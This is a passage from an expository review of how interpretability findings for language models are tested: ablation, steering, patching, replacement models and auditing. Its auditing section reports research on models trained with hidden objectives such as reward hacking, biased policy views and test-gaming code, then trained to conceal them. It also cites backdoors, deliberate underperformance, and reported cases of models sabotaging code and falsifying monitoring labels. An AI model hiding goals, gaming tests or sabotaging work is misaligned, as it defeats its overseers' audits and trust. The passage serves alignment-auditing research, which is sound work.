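Kim and colleagues compared these results with labels for 233 latents, which one of them had carefully assigned with help from another language model. A version with fixed score thresholds instead of human judgment found only 10% of the noisy latents and accepted 58% of them as well explained. The experts and the classifier together found 67–87%. However, the labels the classifier added were much less accurate than the experts' labels, and Kim and colleagues say the reference labels reflect one author's reading rather than independent ground truth.

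The experts also found that the dictionary had divided similar words between two latents arbitrarily. Latent 13143 fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which activated latent 13256. Each description was accurate for its own latent, so only a comparison of the two could reveal the problem.

Agreement is good evidence when the models make their mistakes independently. If each of three models is wrong about a latent 20% of the time, all three are wrong together only 0.8% of the time, and even then they agree only if they make the same mistake. If the same examples mislead all three, they can be wrong together in up to 20% of cases, and agree in all of them. Language models learn from similar text, so they may all explain a latent by a familiar topic rather than an odd pattern of spelling. If their examples come from one collection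 of text, they can all be misled by the illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that agreement may reflect shared biases, and they added the automatic tests as a second source of evidence. But those tests are not fully independent, because Llama wrote one of the three descriptions and was also the judge in two of the tests, and it may favor its own wording. Human reviewers can pick up the same errors. One expert read the models' shared phrases before looking at the texts, searched for the pattern they suggested, and later reversed three judgments. The two experts who formed their own view first did not have this problem. Giving each model examples from a different collection of text would make shared mistakes less likely, but all three would still be describing the latents of a single dictionary.

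## What intervening on a feature shows

Several language models can give the same answer about when a latent fires even if the latent has no effect on the behavior of the model being studied. To test for an effect, researchers change an activation while that model is running and compare the output with that of an unmodified run.

### Ablation, steering and patching

Suppose latent *i* has the direction $d_i$ and the value $z_i$ on the current token. The experimenter runs the model up to the layer in question, changes the latent's value to *c*, and lets the later layers continue from the altered activation:

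$$x' = x + (c - z_i)\,d_i$$

The rest of the activation stays the same, including whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. In *ablation*, *c* is zero or the latent's average value, which removes what the latent contributes on this text. In *steering*, the experimenter picks *c*, often far above or below the normal range, as Templeton and colleagues did when they fixed the code-error latent at three times its maximum. In *activation patching*, *c* is the latent's value on a different text. This is the interchange intervention that InterpBench used for training.

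Patching also works without a dictionary. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with facts about landmarks:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and record the activation of one component, such as an MLP.
2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but replace that component's activation with the recorded one.
3. Check whether the model now continues with "Paris" instead of "Rome".

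If it does, the component probably helps the model recall where a landmark is. To test a single direction *v* of length 1, the experimenter replaces only the reading along *v*. If $x_A$ is the recorded activation and $x_B$ the one to be changed, the result is

$$x_B' = x_B + (v \cdot x_A - v \cdot x_B)\,v$$

Researchers can use the same operation to score a hypothesis about which algorithm a network uses. Given a sentence that opens with Mary and John going to the store and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", GPT-2 adds "Mary". One proposed algorithm stores whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause, then answers with the other name. Here the stored position is second, because John is repeated. If the experimenter swaps in the position from a sentence where the repeated name came first, the algorithm answers "John". The experimenter then makes the same swap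 in the network, along the direction thought to hold the position. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

### Which claim a causal effect supports

A latent may track a concept only because the two occur together in ordinary text, and later layers might not use it. An intervention changes the latent's activation while keeping the text the same, so any change in the output must come from the change in activation. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Jing Huang and others on neurons whose activations correlated strongly with a concept but had little or no effect on predictions that involved it.

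If intervening on a direction changes the model's output, that is evidence that the model uses the direction, at least on the prompts tested. Like a good attribute-editing score, it is much weaker evidence that the direction is a unit of the model's computation. Even the evidence of use is not conclusive, because an intervention can produce the expected output through a pathway that the model does not normally use.

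### A patch that opens an unused path

Makelov and colleagues constructed a network with three hidden units in which this happens. For an input *x*, the hidden activation and the output are

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

The output always equals the input. Unit 1 holds the input but does not affect the output. Unit 2 is dormant, meaning that it is always zero, but a nonzero value would change the output. Unit 3 alone passes the input to the output.

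An experimenter now patches from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction halfway between units 1 and 2, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The two activations are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1). Their readings along *v* differ by $4/\sqrt{2}$, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) and the activation becomes (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the experimenter had patched unit 3. Patching unit 1 alone would not change the output, because the output doesn't depend on it, and patching unit 2 alone would do nothing because it is zero in both runs. Patching along *v* changes the output because it uses the difference in unit 1 between the two runs to change unit 2, which does affect the output.

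Transformer MLPs have plenty of room for such combinations. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation space have no effect on what it adds. Makelov and colleagues looked for the variable that holds the position of the repeated name, using *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it has the desired effect on the output. According to an earlier analysis by Kevin Wang and others, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write this position to the residual stream and later heads read it, while the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. Makelov and colleagues applied DAS separately to that MLP and to the residual stream after layer 8.

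| What they patched | Preference for the right name removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

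The middle column measures the drop in the log-odds of the right name against the wrong one. At 100%, the model has no preference left on average. Patching the direction in the MLP removed almost half the preference, although patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened it. Most of the direction's effect disappeared after removing the part that has no effect on the MLP's output. For the residual stream, the "disconnected part" is the part that has no effect on the three main heads reading the name's position, and removing it made little difference.

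Makelov and colleagues could find an effective direction even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. A successful patch therefore does not show that the MLP learned anything about names. They found a similar pattern for facts in a larger version of GPT-2. Patching one direction in an MLP could change the model's output for the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome, but patching the whole MLP had almost no effect.

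### Illusion or geometry

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They argue that the test of removing the disconnected part also condemns directions that are plainly correct, such as unit 3 in the small network. Its direction splits into two parts:

$$(0, 0, 1) = (0, -0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2)$$

The first part doesn't affect the output, because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. Patching only the second part from 5 into 1 gives an output of 1.8, so a fifth of the effect remains.

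That figure depends on the length of the remaining arrow, which is only about 0.45. Makelov and colleagues scale the arrow to length 1 before patching along it. Doing the same here gives an output of 5, so the whole effect remains. But the misleading direction also passes this scaled test, because the network has only one output and every direction that affects that output leaves the same line. We therefore can't tell from this small network whether the test is sound. An MLP in GPT-2 has 768 outputs, so a direction there can fail the test.

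Wu and colleagues also argue, independently of this calculation, that ordinary texts make activations vary in many directions, including some that the next step ignores, and that there is no reason to expect a genuine representation to avoid those directions. They add that a direction that flips only 4.2% of answers is the result of a failed search rather than a deceptive success. The log-odds measure can exaggerate such an effect. If the probability of the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, about half the preference is gone but the answer is the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components usually share a task, so three with an effect of this size could together flip the answer.

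The two sides agree on most of the facts. Both expect such directions to be common in MLPs, and both find the name's position mainly in the residual stream after layer 8, where Wu and colleagues measured an interchange intervention accuracy of 70%. They disagree about what an explanation should describe. Makelov and colleagues treat heads and MLPs as meaningful boundaries. They find it implausible that every MLP between components that pass information along contains two subspaces whose effects normally cancel, though this one might. They concede that in the small network, rotating the axes makes the misleading direction look like the faithful one. Wu and colleagues regard the direction and its effect as real facts about how the network represents information.

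The near-zero effect of the whole MLP and the result with random weights support Makelov and colleagues' view of how GPT-2 normally chooses a name. The MLP direction is still a correct, though weak, example of a change that can alter the answer. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in places that all the information has to pass through, such as the residual stream, and checking a direction by more than its effect on the output.

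### Compensation and abnormal activations

Ablation can also miss a component that the model uses. Suppose component *a* normally supplies 1 to the output, and a later component supplies max(0, 1 − *a*). In an ordinary run, the later component adds nothing. If an experimenter sets *a* to zero, the later component adds 1 and the output does not change, even though *a* normally supplies all of it. McGrath and others (2023), cited by Makelov and colleagues, found this kind of backup behavior in large language models, and the original analysis of the name task in GPT-2 also found backup heads. The lack of an effect is therefore weak evidence that a model does not use a component, unless the experimenter also checks how later components respond.

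Large edits can also mislead because the later layers were trained on activations that texts produce, and setting a latent to three times its maximum may produce an activation unlike any of them. Negative values are even more unusual, since the latents in these dictionaries are never negative on real text. The model's response may therefore differ from how it normally uses the latent. Taking the value from another text avoids extreme settings but can still produce abnormal combinations. In the small network, both source activations were ordinary, yet the patch set unit 2 to 2, although it is otherwise always zero.

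### Any algorithm, given a free enough map

Distributed alignment search looks for a direction, but a match between a network and an algorithm doesn't have to be linear. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens when nonlinear matches are allowed. An *alignment map* translates a layer's activation into new coordinates without losing information. The experimenter swaps some of these coordinates between two runs and translates the result back.

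Sutter and colleagues proved that a perfect map exists between a network and any algorithm for the same task, under five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to arrange the algorithm's variables in the right order.
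- The network solves the task.

The second and third conditions make this possible. If every input produces a distinct activation, a complicated enough map can in effect identify the input, compute the algorithm's output after the swap, and select an activation that makes the network produce that output. The map then performs the computation that the experimenter attributes to the network. The search through explanations of XOR networks had already shown that a match need not be unique, but this result shows that almost any algorithm can match.

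The theorem shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also trained some. They used the task with two names and Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest had learned the task. With a flexible nonlinear map, they reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% on models of every size with random weights. These models could not do the task, so the score can't show how a model does it. The maps worked on new sentences, but not when those sentences used names absent from training.

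Restricting the map prevents the trivial result but adds an assumption. If the map can only select neurons, we assume that neurons hold the variables. If it is linear, we assume that each variable occupies a linear subspace. When a linear map fails, the algorithm may be wrong, or the network may store the variable in a form that a linear map cannot capture. In a small network that compared pairs of inputs, for example, linear maps did much worse at the third layer than at the first, while nonlinear maps showed no such difference. The linear results alone would suggest that the variables had disappeared by the third layer.

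In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose as the model learned the task, while the most flexible maps were nearly perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to favor the linear hypothesis here, but they cannot justify the preference formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even these maps may have learned part of the task. An experimenter who steers a latent also assumes linearity, but has less freedom to force a result, because the autoencoder fixed the direction without regard to its effect on the output.

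### Replacement models

Intervening on one latent reveals little about the steps between the input and the answer. To trace those steps, researchers build a *replacement model*, which replaces part of the original model's computation with units that are easier to interpret. These units usually come from a *transcoder*, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but predicts an MLP's output from its input. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a *cross-layer transcoder*, in which each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the outputs of the MLPs at that layer and all later ones.

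They first tested it on an 18-layer model by replacing all the MLPs. On prompts where the original model predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence, the replacement model's top prediction matched the original's half the time. To study one prompt more closely, they built a *local* replacement model, which keeps the attention patterns from the original run and adds *error nodes* to correct the transcoder's errors. The result is an *attribution graph*, a diagram of active latents, input tokens, error nodes and possible outputs, with a line for each direct contribution. Pruning removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the behavior explained by about 20%.

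The local model's output exactly matches the original model's on the prompt it was built for, but the error nodes guarantee this however bad the transcoder is. Suppose an MLP outputs 10 and the transcoder predicts 7. The error node adds the missing 3. If the experimenter then silences an earlier latent, the real MLP's output might fall to 4 and the transcoder's prediction to 2. The error stays at 3, so the local model gives 5 instead of 4. Only an intervention like this reveals whether the two models work alike, a property Ameisen and colleagues call *mechanistic faithfulness*.

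Error nodes, which represent what the transcoder missed, also limit what the graph can explain. Researchers can't interpret them, and they have no incoming lines, so if an important step happens in one, the graph shows its effect but not its causes. Because the attention patterns are fixed, researchers can see what information moved from one token to another, but not why it moved.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's production models, using a transcoder with 30 million latents. In one example, the model completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas and then, together with latents for "capital", to Austin. It also contained a shorter path that skipped Texas.

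Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues treated it as a hypothesis and tested it by intervening on the original model. They had fixed the labels and groups of latents beforehand. Inhibiting the Dallas latents weakened the Texas latents but hardly affected the latents for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited the latents for saying a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals. They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found the latents for California. When they substituted these for the Texas latents in the original prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

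This is good evidence for the intermediate step, because the swap produced the specific answer the graph predicted, whereas disruption alone could have produced almost any answer. Some other checks are weaker. The experimenters hold latents at chosen values up to a certain layer, so any direct effects they measure before that layer automatically agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely mostly on changes in the model's output.

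The people who built the method informally estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from these successes, and they say that even in those the account covers only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

### Right outputs by the wrong mechanism

A replacement can have the wrong mechanism even when it makes almost no errors. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained transcoders to imitate a layer that takes the absolute value of each input number separately. The layer does this with two units per number:

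$$|x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

The transcoder found the same units on random data. Olah then made 5% of the training examples identical, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder developed an extra latent that fired on this example and produced the full output for it. Training favors this solution because the sparsity penalty is smaller for one active latent than for three. The outputs were correct, but nothing in the original layer recognizes the example.

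The difference appears when the input changes slightly. Suppose the extra latent adds $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$ to each of the first three outputs. On the repeated example, it gives the correct outputs of 1, 1 and 1. If $x_1$ drops to 0.5, the correct outputs are 0.5, 1 and 1, but this latent gives 0.5 for all three. Olah added a penalty for differences in how the two respond to small changes in the input. The penalty removed the memorizing latent, but some other latents remained slightly off. Olah calls the work very preliminary and does not expect a perfect match to be the right target for models with superposition.

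The cross-layer design may have a bias of its own. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that, in a toy model of logical operations with a known algorithm, these transcoders can replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations that produces the same behavior. Their latents can write directly to later layers, so they can skip the steps in between. This bias would hide intermediate steps rather than invent them, so it is not evidence against the Texas step in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The shortcut from Dallas to Austin is more doubtful, since part of it could come from the transcoder.

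### Coffee and coffins

Published examples don't show how reliably interventions work on latents that weren't chosen for a demonstration. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce the main results of Templeton and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B, using public autoencoders with about 32,000 latents for each of the model's 32 layers. They reproduced the basic results. A latent in layer 18 labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" fired on coffee in English, German and Japanese. Amplifying it changed the model's completion of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee.

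Other latents did not match their labels. One in layer 29, labeled "references to coffee", fired on the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". Suppressing it in a sentence about a funeral made the model write "casket" instead of "coffin". Testing only sentences about coffee could have seemed to confirm the label, because a latent for "coff" would affect those too. The funeral sentence distinguished the two interpretations, and both firing and steering supported "coff" rather than coffee.

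Layer 18 had five latents with labels about coffee. Ronge and colleagues chose ten words or phrases to fit each label, but the intended latent was the most active for only two of the five lists. Three latents in different layers had the same label, "references to coffee", but differed in when they fired and in the effects of steering them.

The results of steering also depended on its strength. Amplifying a tennis latent by a coefficient of 1 changed the model's answer about its favorite sport from baseball to soccer, and tennis appeared only at 2. A latent for coffee's effects on health produced coffee at 5 and hot tea at 6, and at 8 the output's grammar began to break down. Steering a latent for pigeons and "airborne topics" made the model name the American robin as an example of a bird at all three strengths tested. Steering middle layers gave the best control. Steering early layers tended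 to cause chaotic output, and steering late layers had little effect.

These examples were chosen from one model and one set of autoencoders, so they show that failures are easy to find but not how common they are. The steering examples are also single short completions with a fixed random seed. The move from baseball to soccer might be weak evidence about the tennis latent, since any small disturbance could tip the model toward another popular sport. Ronge and colleagues accept that a failure may come from the latent, its automatic label or the steering itself. They conclude that research should concentrate on predicting and controlling what a model outputs, and compare this to approving a drug on evidence of its effects without knowing every pathway it acts on. Evidence of that kind would require trials on many prompts and at several strengths, with side effects recorded, which is far more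 than most demonstrations of steering provide.

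## Planting known answers in real language models

An intervention is easier to judge if the experimenter already knows part of the right answer. Researchers know the whole answer for compiled transformers, but those models have learned nothing from text. In models that did learn from text, researchers can write prompts whose relevant properties they control, or train in an extra behavior and see whether somebody else can find it. The first method gives them exact knowledge of the inputs and the second gives them some knowledge of what the model does, but neither shows which internal features are involved.

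### Attributes chosen by people

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) returned to the task in which GPT-2 Small has to name the person John gives something to. The researchers described each prompt by three attributes: the indirect object (Mary in the earlier example), the subject (John, the repeated name), and which of the two comes first. They generated the prompts themselves, so they knew all three values for each one.

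They used these labels to calculate a *supervised dictionary*, with one direction for every value of every attribute. If $\bar{x}$ is the average activation over all prompts and $\bar{x}_v$ is the average over prompts in which an attribute has the value *v*, then

$$u_v = \bar{x}_v - \bar{x}, \qquad \hat{x} = \bar{x} + u_{\text{object}} + u_{\text{subject}} + u_{\text{order}}$$

Three directions and a constant therefore reconstruct each activation. Averaging isolates the contribution of "Mary" only because the attributes are independent in these prompts. If "Mary" usually appeared with "John", its direction would include part of the direction for "John", and the paper recommends linear regression for such cases. If an attribute is not linearly detectable, its directions shrink to zero as the data grows, so with enough data the calculation won't produce a spurious direction.

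To change the indirect object from Mary to Anna, an experimenter subtracts the direction for Mary and adds the one for Anna. Makelov and colleagues compared such edits with swapping in whole activations from a prompt that had the new value. For every edit they tested in the circuit that Kevin Wang and others had described, the model gave the same answer under both methods more than 80% of the time. Edits to the subject were a weak test, because the answers often matched even without an edit.

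The supervised dictionary then served as a benchmark for sparse autoencoders. Makelov and colleagues trained some on activations from the task's own prompts and others on activations from general web text. They tested *approximation* by replacing activations with their reconstructions and checking whether GPT-2 could still do the task. To test *control*, they searched, without using the latents' labels, for a limited number of latents to remove or add that would bring the activation as close as possible to the one from the altered prompt. To test *interpretability*, they calculated F1 scores for how well each latent's firing matched the attributes, including combinations such as a group of up to ten names.

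| Test | Supervised dictionary | Autoencoder, task prompts | Autoencoder, web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation | Good | Clearly worse | Worse still |
| Control | One direction removed, one added | With up to six latents, changes the order and, to a small extent, the indirect object | Often needs 32 or more latents for a noticeable effect |
| Interpretability | Perfect by construction | Many latents with high F1 | Many latents with high F1 |

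The last column shows that latents can fire in line with a sensible label and still give little control. The edits with web-text autoencoders were also very large. They often removed nearly everything the autoencoder had reconstructed, which amounts to replacing the activation rather than changing one variable in it.

As a baseline, Makelov and colleagues trained task-specific autoencoders with fixed random directions. These gave much less control than ordinary task-specific autoencoders, so this test can distinguish learned directions from random ones, which several substitute scores barely did. But the random-direction autoencoders gave about as much control as those trained on web text, the kind researchers normally use. This is a poor result for the web-text autoencoders, although the researchers did not tune the training thoroughly and tested only one task in one small model.

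The benchmark also showed that an autoencoder can miss a variable that matters because another variable in the same activation is slightly stronger. At one attention head, removing either the subject or the indirect object from the activation had a similar effect on GPT-2's preference between the names. Yet the autoencoders found latents for many individual indirect objects but for few subjects. The directions for indirect objects were slightly longer than those for subjects, so Makelov and colleagues subtracted a growing fraction of them from the activations and trained new autoencoders. The more they subtracted, the more latents for subjects appeared. The autoencoders also often split the order of the names, which has only two values, among ten or more latents with no clear meaning.

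### Whose attributes are they?

The success of the supervised dictionary shows that people can divide GPT-2's activations on this task into the three attributes. GPT-2 may divide them differently. Suppose someone adds half of the direction for the order to each name's direction:

$$u_{\text{Mary}} + u_{\text{John}} + u_{\text{order}} = \left(u_{\text{Mary}} + \tfrac{1}{2}u_{\text{order}}\right) + \left(u_{\text{John}} + \tfrac{1}{2}u_{\text{order}}\right)$$

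The dictionary on the right has entries such as "Mary as the indirect object, in first place". It rebuilds every activation just as well, with two active directions instead of three. It also allows the same edits, though changing the order means replacing two entries. The labels are correct in both dictionaries, and the tests can't show which entries GPT-2 computes with.

Makelov and colleagues tried other sets of attributes and found none that worked better. A more flexible set nearly reproduced the original directions after a similar change of variables. The researchers accept that many descriptions could fit equally well, so a test built on one of them could penalize an autoencoder for finding another. The control test reduces this risk by ignoring labels, but does not remove it, because people still chose which attributes to control. An autoencoder that fails has not separated the subject,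 the indirect object and their order into a few latents, but it could still have found units that the model uses.

### The hidden-objective game

Researchers could inject known features into a real model by hand, but Makelov and colleagues note that these artificial features, like those in a toy model, may lack something important. Training a model to show a chosen behavior avoids part of this problem, because the training process determines how the network produces that behavior.

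In 2025, Samuel Marks and others planted a hidden objective in a language model. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* presents the model as a testbed for alignment audits, which are investigations of AI systems for hidden or unintended behavior. The objective was a form of reward hacking, or seeking high scores from the training process rather than doing what the designers wanted. The researchers also trained the model to conceal the objective, then asked four teams who did not know it to investigate. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the teams found it. They contrast this with a game run by Jordan Taylor and others, in which observing only the models' inputs and outputs was not enough to identify those that deliberately underperformed.

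The organizers knew the objective they had trained into the model, so they could mark a team's answer right or wrong. But a score of three out of four reflects people, tools and access together, so it doesn't show how much any one tool contributed. A team also can't repeat the audit after learning the answer. Researchers therefore replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can repeat an audit as often as needed. Anthropic reported in July 2025 that its agents had uncovered hidden goals, and it released an open-source replication of the original model that December.

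### Fifty-six models with something to hide

AuditBench extends the game to 14 behaviors. Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, to play a fictional assistant, each with one of these behaviors. One version gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally. Another subtly favors Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third responds to impossible programming problems with code written only to pass the test cases.

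Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behavior in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the assistant had shown the behavior. Many of the models readily confessed when asked, so they were trained not to. One method taught the model to imitate answers that revealed nothing, and the other also penalized confessions. The four combinations of training, applied to fourteen behaviors, produced 56 models.

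The experimenters know the intended behavior and the training data. They also tested each model on 50 scenarios designed to bring out its behavior, and every model showed it more strongly than the original Llama did. This check matters because training doesn't always have the intended result. Shone and Dunlap studied models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge and found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

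The auditor in AuditBench is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 that can chat with the model being audited and use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it gives ten guesses, and it succeeds if a language model judges that any of them matches the planted behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
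| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Fixing the start of the answer, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from an automated auditor, Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

In the three best tools, a second language model writes many different prompts and collects the responses, without looking inside the audited model. Sparse autoencoders helped little with any of the four kinds of training. Steering toward honesty worsened the results because the steered models often falsely admitted to misbehavior, and the agent followed these false leads.

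Autoencoders did help in one case study, on a model that was skeptical of proposals to regulate AI. The agent found this bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, and in 8 of 16 with descriptions of active latents. Sheshadri and colleagues chose this example from many combinations of tool and behavior, so part of the improvement may be luck. Other tools did better than autoencoders on the same model. The agent found the bias in 14 runs with an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, and in 15 with each of two tools that used generated prompts.

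The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the models were trained. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents and then trained to imitate answers that revealed nothing. On models trained on demonstrations and penalized for confessing, it succeeded in 22.2%, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A researcher who tested a tool only on the easier models could conclude that it was ready for use when it barely worked on the harder ones.

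### Comparing a model with its earlier version

An auditor who also has the original model can look for what fine-tuning changed. Neurons are convenient because both models have the same ones, so the auditor doesn't need a dictionary or a way to match latents. In November 2026 Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of several fine-tuned models with its counterpart in the original. Their examples included *backdoors*, behaviors set off by a trigger, and *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave more widely. They also studied *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a preference from seemingly unrelated data, such as lists of numbers.

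They looked for the neurons behind each trained behavior and used them to build auditing methods that work from the weights. Neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviors, and fine-tuning seemed to reuse functions that the neurons already had. If fine-tuning generally does this, descriptions of a model's neurons could remain useful after further training, whether or not neurons are the right units for explaining a computation.

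With both versions available, researchers know exactly how every weight changed, but not how to divide the change into features. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behavior as an *adapter*, a pair of narrow matrices *B* and *A* whose product they added to existing weights. The adapters had rank 64, so the change to any one weight matrix has at most 64 independent directions. But, as with word embeddings, multiplying *B* by an invertible matrix and *A* by the inverse gives different directions and exactly the same model, so even somebody who planted the behavior can't read its features off the adapter.

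The training data also doesn't identify which latents cause a behavior, so it can't be used to check a list of them. OpenAI ranked the latents of a sparse autoencoder in two ways to find those responsible for misalignment that researchers had trained into a model. One ranking used differences in activation, and the other estimated how much each latent contributed to the misaligned answers. The top 100 latents in the second ranking included more that could steer the model toward or away from misalignment than the top 100 in the first. OpenAI expected this, because a latent can become more active during fine-tuning without causing the behavior.

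### What an audit tests

A successful audit is evidence that a tool helps people find behaviors, but much weaker evidence that any particular label it supplied is correct. In the example about AI regulation, the latents had descriptions related to AI governance, regulation and criticism of government. These prompted the agent to ask about AI policy, and the model's answers revealed the bias. The audit could have succeeded even if one of the latents actually fired on any text about government, or had no effect on the biased answers.

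An accurate label can also fail to help the auditing agent. For the model that wrote code only to pass tests, the autoencoder produced a description of the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. Sheshadri and colleagues consider this description directly relevant, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behavior. The agent also misread some evidence from outside the network. When summaries of conversations described a model becoming more and more enthusiastic, it interpreted this as flattery of the user. A low success rate may therefore reflect the agent's weaknesses more than the dictionary's.

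*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method that puts activations into words, and reports that agents using it beat baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. This result measures whether the investigation succeeded, not whether each sentence the method produced was accurate. The same distinction applies to any method that supplies leads. Such a method can be wrong often and still be useful if its users can check each lead easily, as they can when the model will show the behavior in conversation.

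### Do planted behaviors resemble natural ones?

A tool that finds planted behaviors might rely on traces that only planting leaves. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found strong traces of this kind in 33 fine-tuned models. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the difference between the two models' activations at each of the first five tokens. They then translated these average differences into likely words and used them for steering.

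The texts had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, but the differences often revealed its subject. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the words included "culinary". When this model was steered and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began describing a baking method instead. An AI agent with this evidence and five exchanges with the models identified the general purpose of the training in 91% of cases. The best agent without the evidence succeeded in 39%, even with 50 exchanges.

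Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace comes from overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can lower its loss by representing baking regardless of the text. To test this, they set the fine-tuned models' activations along the average difference back to the original models' values. This made the fine-tuned models worse at predicting their training documents. Two of the three models tested also got better at predicting ordinary text, which is expected if the trace is a side effect of narrow training.

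Mixing unrelated text into the training documents weakened the traces. One unrelated text for every ten training documents reduced them substantially, and with equal amounts of each, the agents mostly could no longer identify the training. But some models also learned the false facts less well, so the traces may have weakened partly because less was planted. Broad training, the kind that turns a model into a chatbot, left little or no trace. Half of the training examples for the demonstration-trained models in AuditBench were ordinary conversations, which may be one reason those models were harder to audit.

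Natural behaviors could therefore be harder to find than planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that this may be true of their own models, and say that nobody knows which kind of training best approximates the difficulty of auditing future systems. For some tools, though, natural behaviors could be easier to find. The autoencoder in AuditBench was trained on the original Llama, before any behavior was planted, so it may have had no latent that closely matched a planted behavior. An autoencoder trained on a model that already had a natural behavior might do better.

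Planted behaviors also give auditors a target that they wouldn't have in practice. Each AuditBench model has one planted behavior, and the scoring counts only that one. Llama has quirks of its own, so an agent can find a real problem that wasn't planted and still fail. In a production model, nobody knows how many hidden behaviors there are, if any, and a success rate on planted behaviors can't be used to estimate how many an audit missed.

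Some tests more closely resemble the cases that matter. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that its pre-deployment audits could catch a model trained to overtly sabotage the company, though a model that hid its sabotage might be harder to catch. That July it presented case studies in which frontier models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels used for monitoring AI. Behaviors like these would make more realistic tests if no developer had deliberately trained models to show them. But researchers would then know only what the model did, and would have to work out which parts of its training caused the behavior.

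## Testing an interpretation as a hypothesis

Most interpretations of a production model have no planted answer to check against, so researchers have to test them like other scientific hypotheses, using predictions that could turn out to be wrong. Sharkey and colleagues complain that the field often mistakes hypotheses for conclusions, and they suggest several ways to test whether a hypothesis makes good predictions about a network.

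One way to test an interpretation is to use it to predict activations. A person who knows only a latent's label should be able to predict when the latent will fire on new texts and what ablating it will change. A more demanding test is to explain odd failures. Hilton and others used their account of a network trained by reinforcement learning to explain cases where it missed the maximum reward. Researchers can also use an interpretation to design an input that fools the network. If the interpretation is detailed enough, they can build a replacement from it, as Cammarata and others did when they swapped parts of a curve detector in an image model for simple handcrafted parts.

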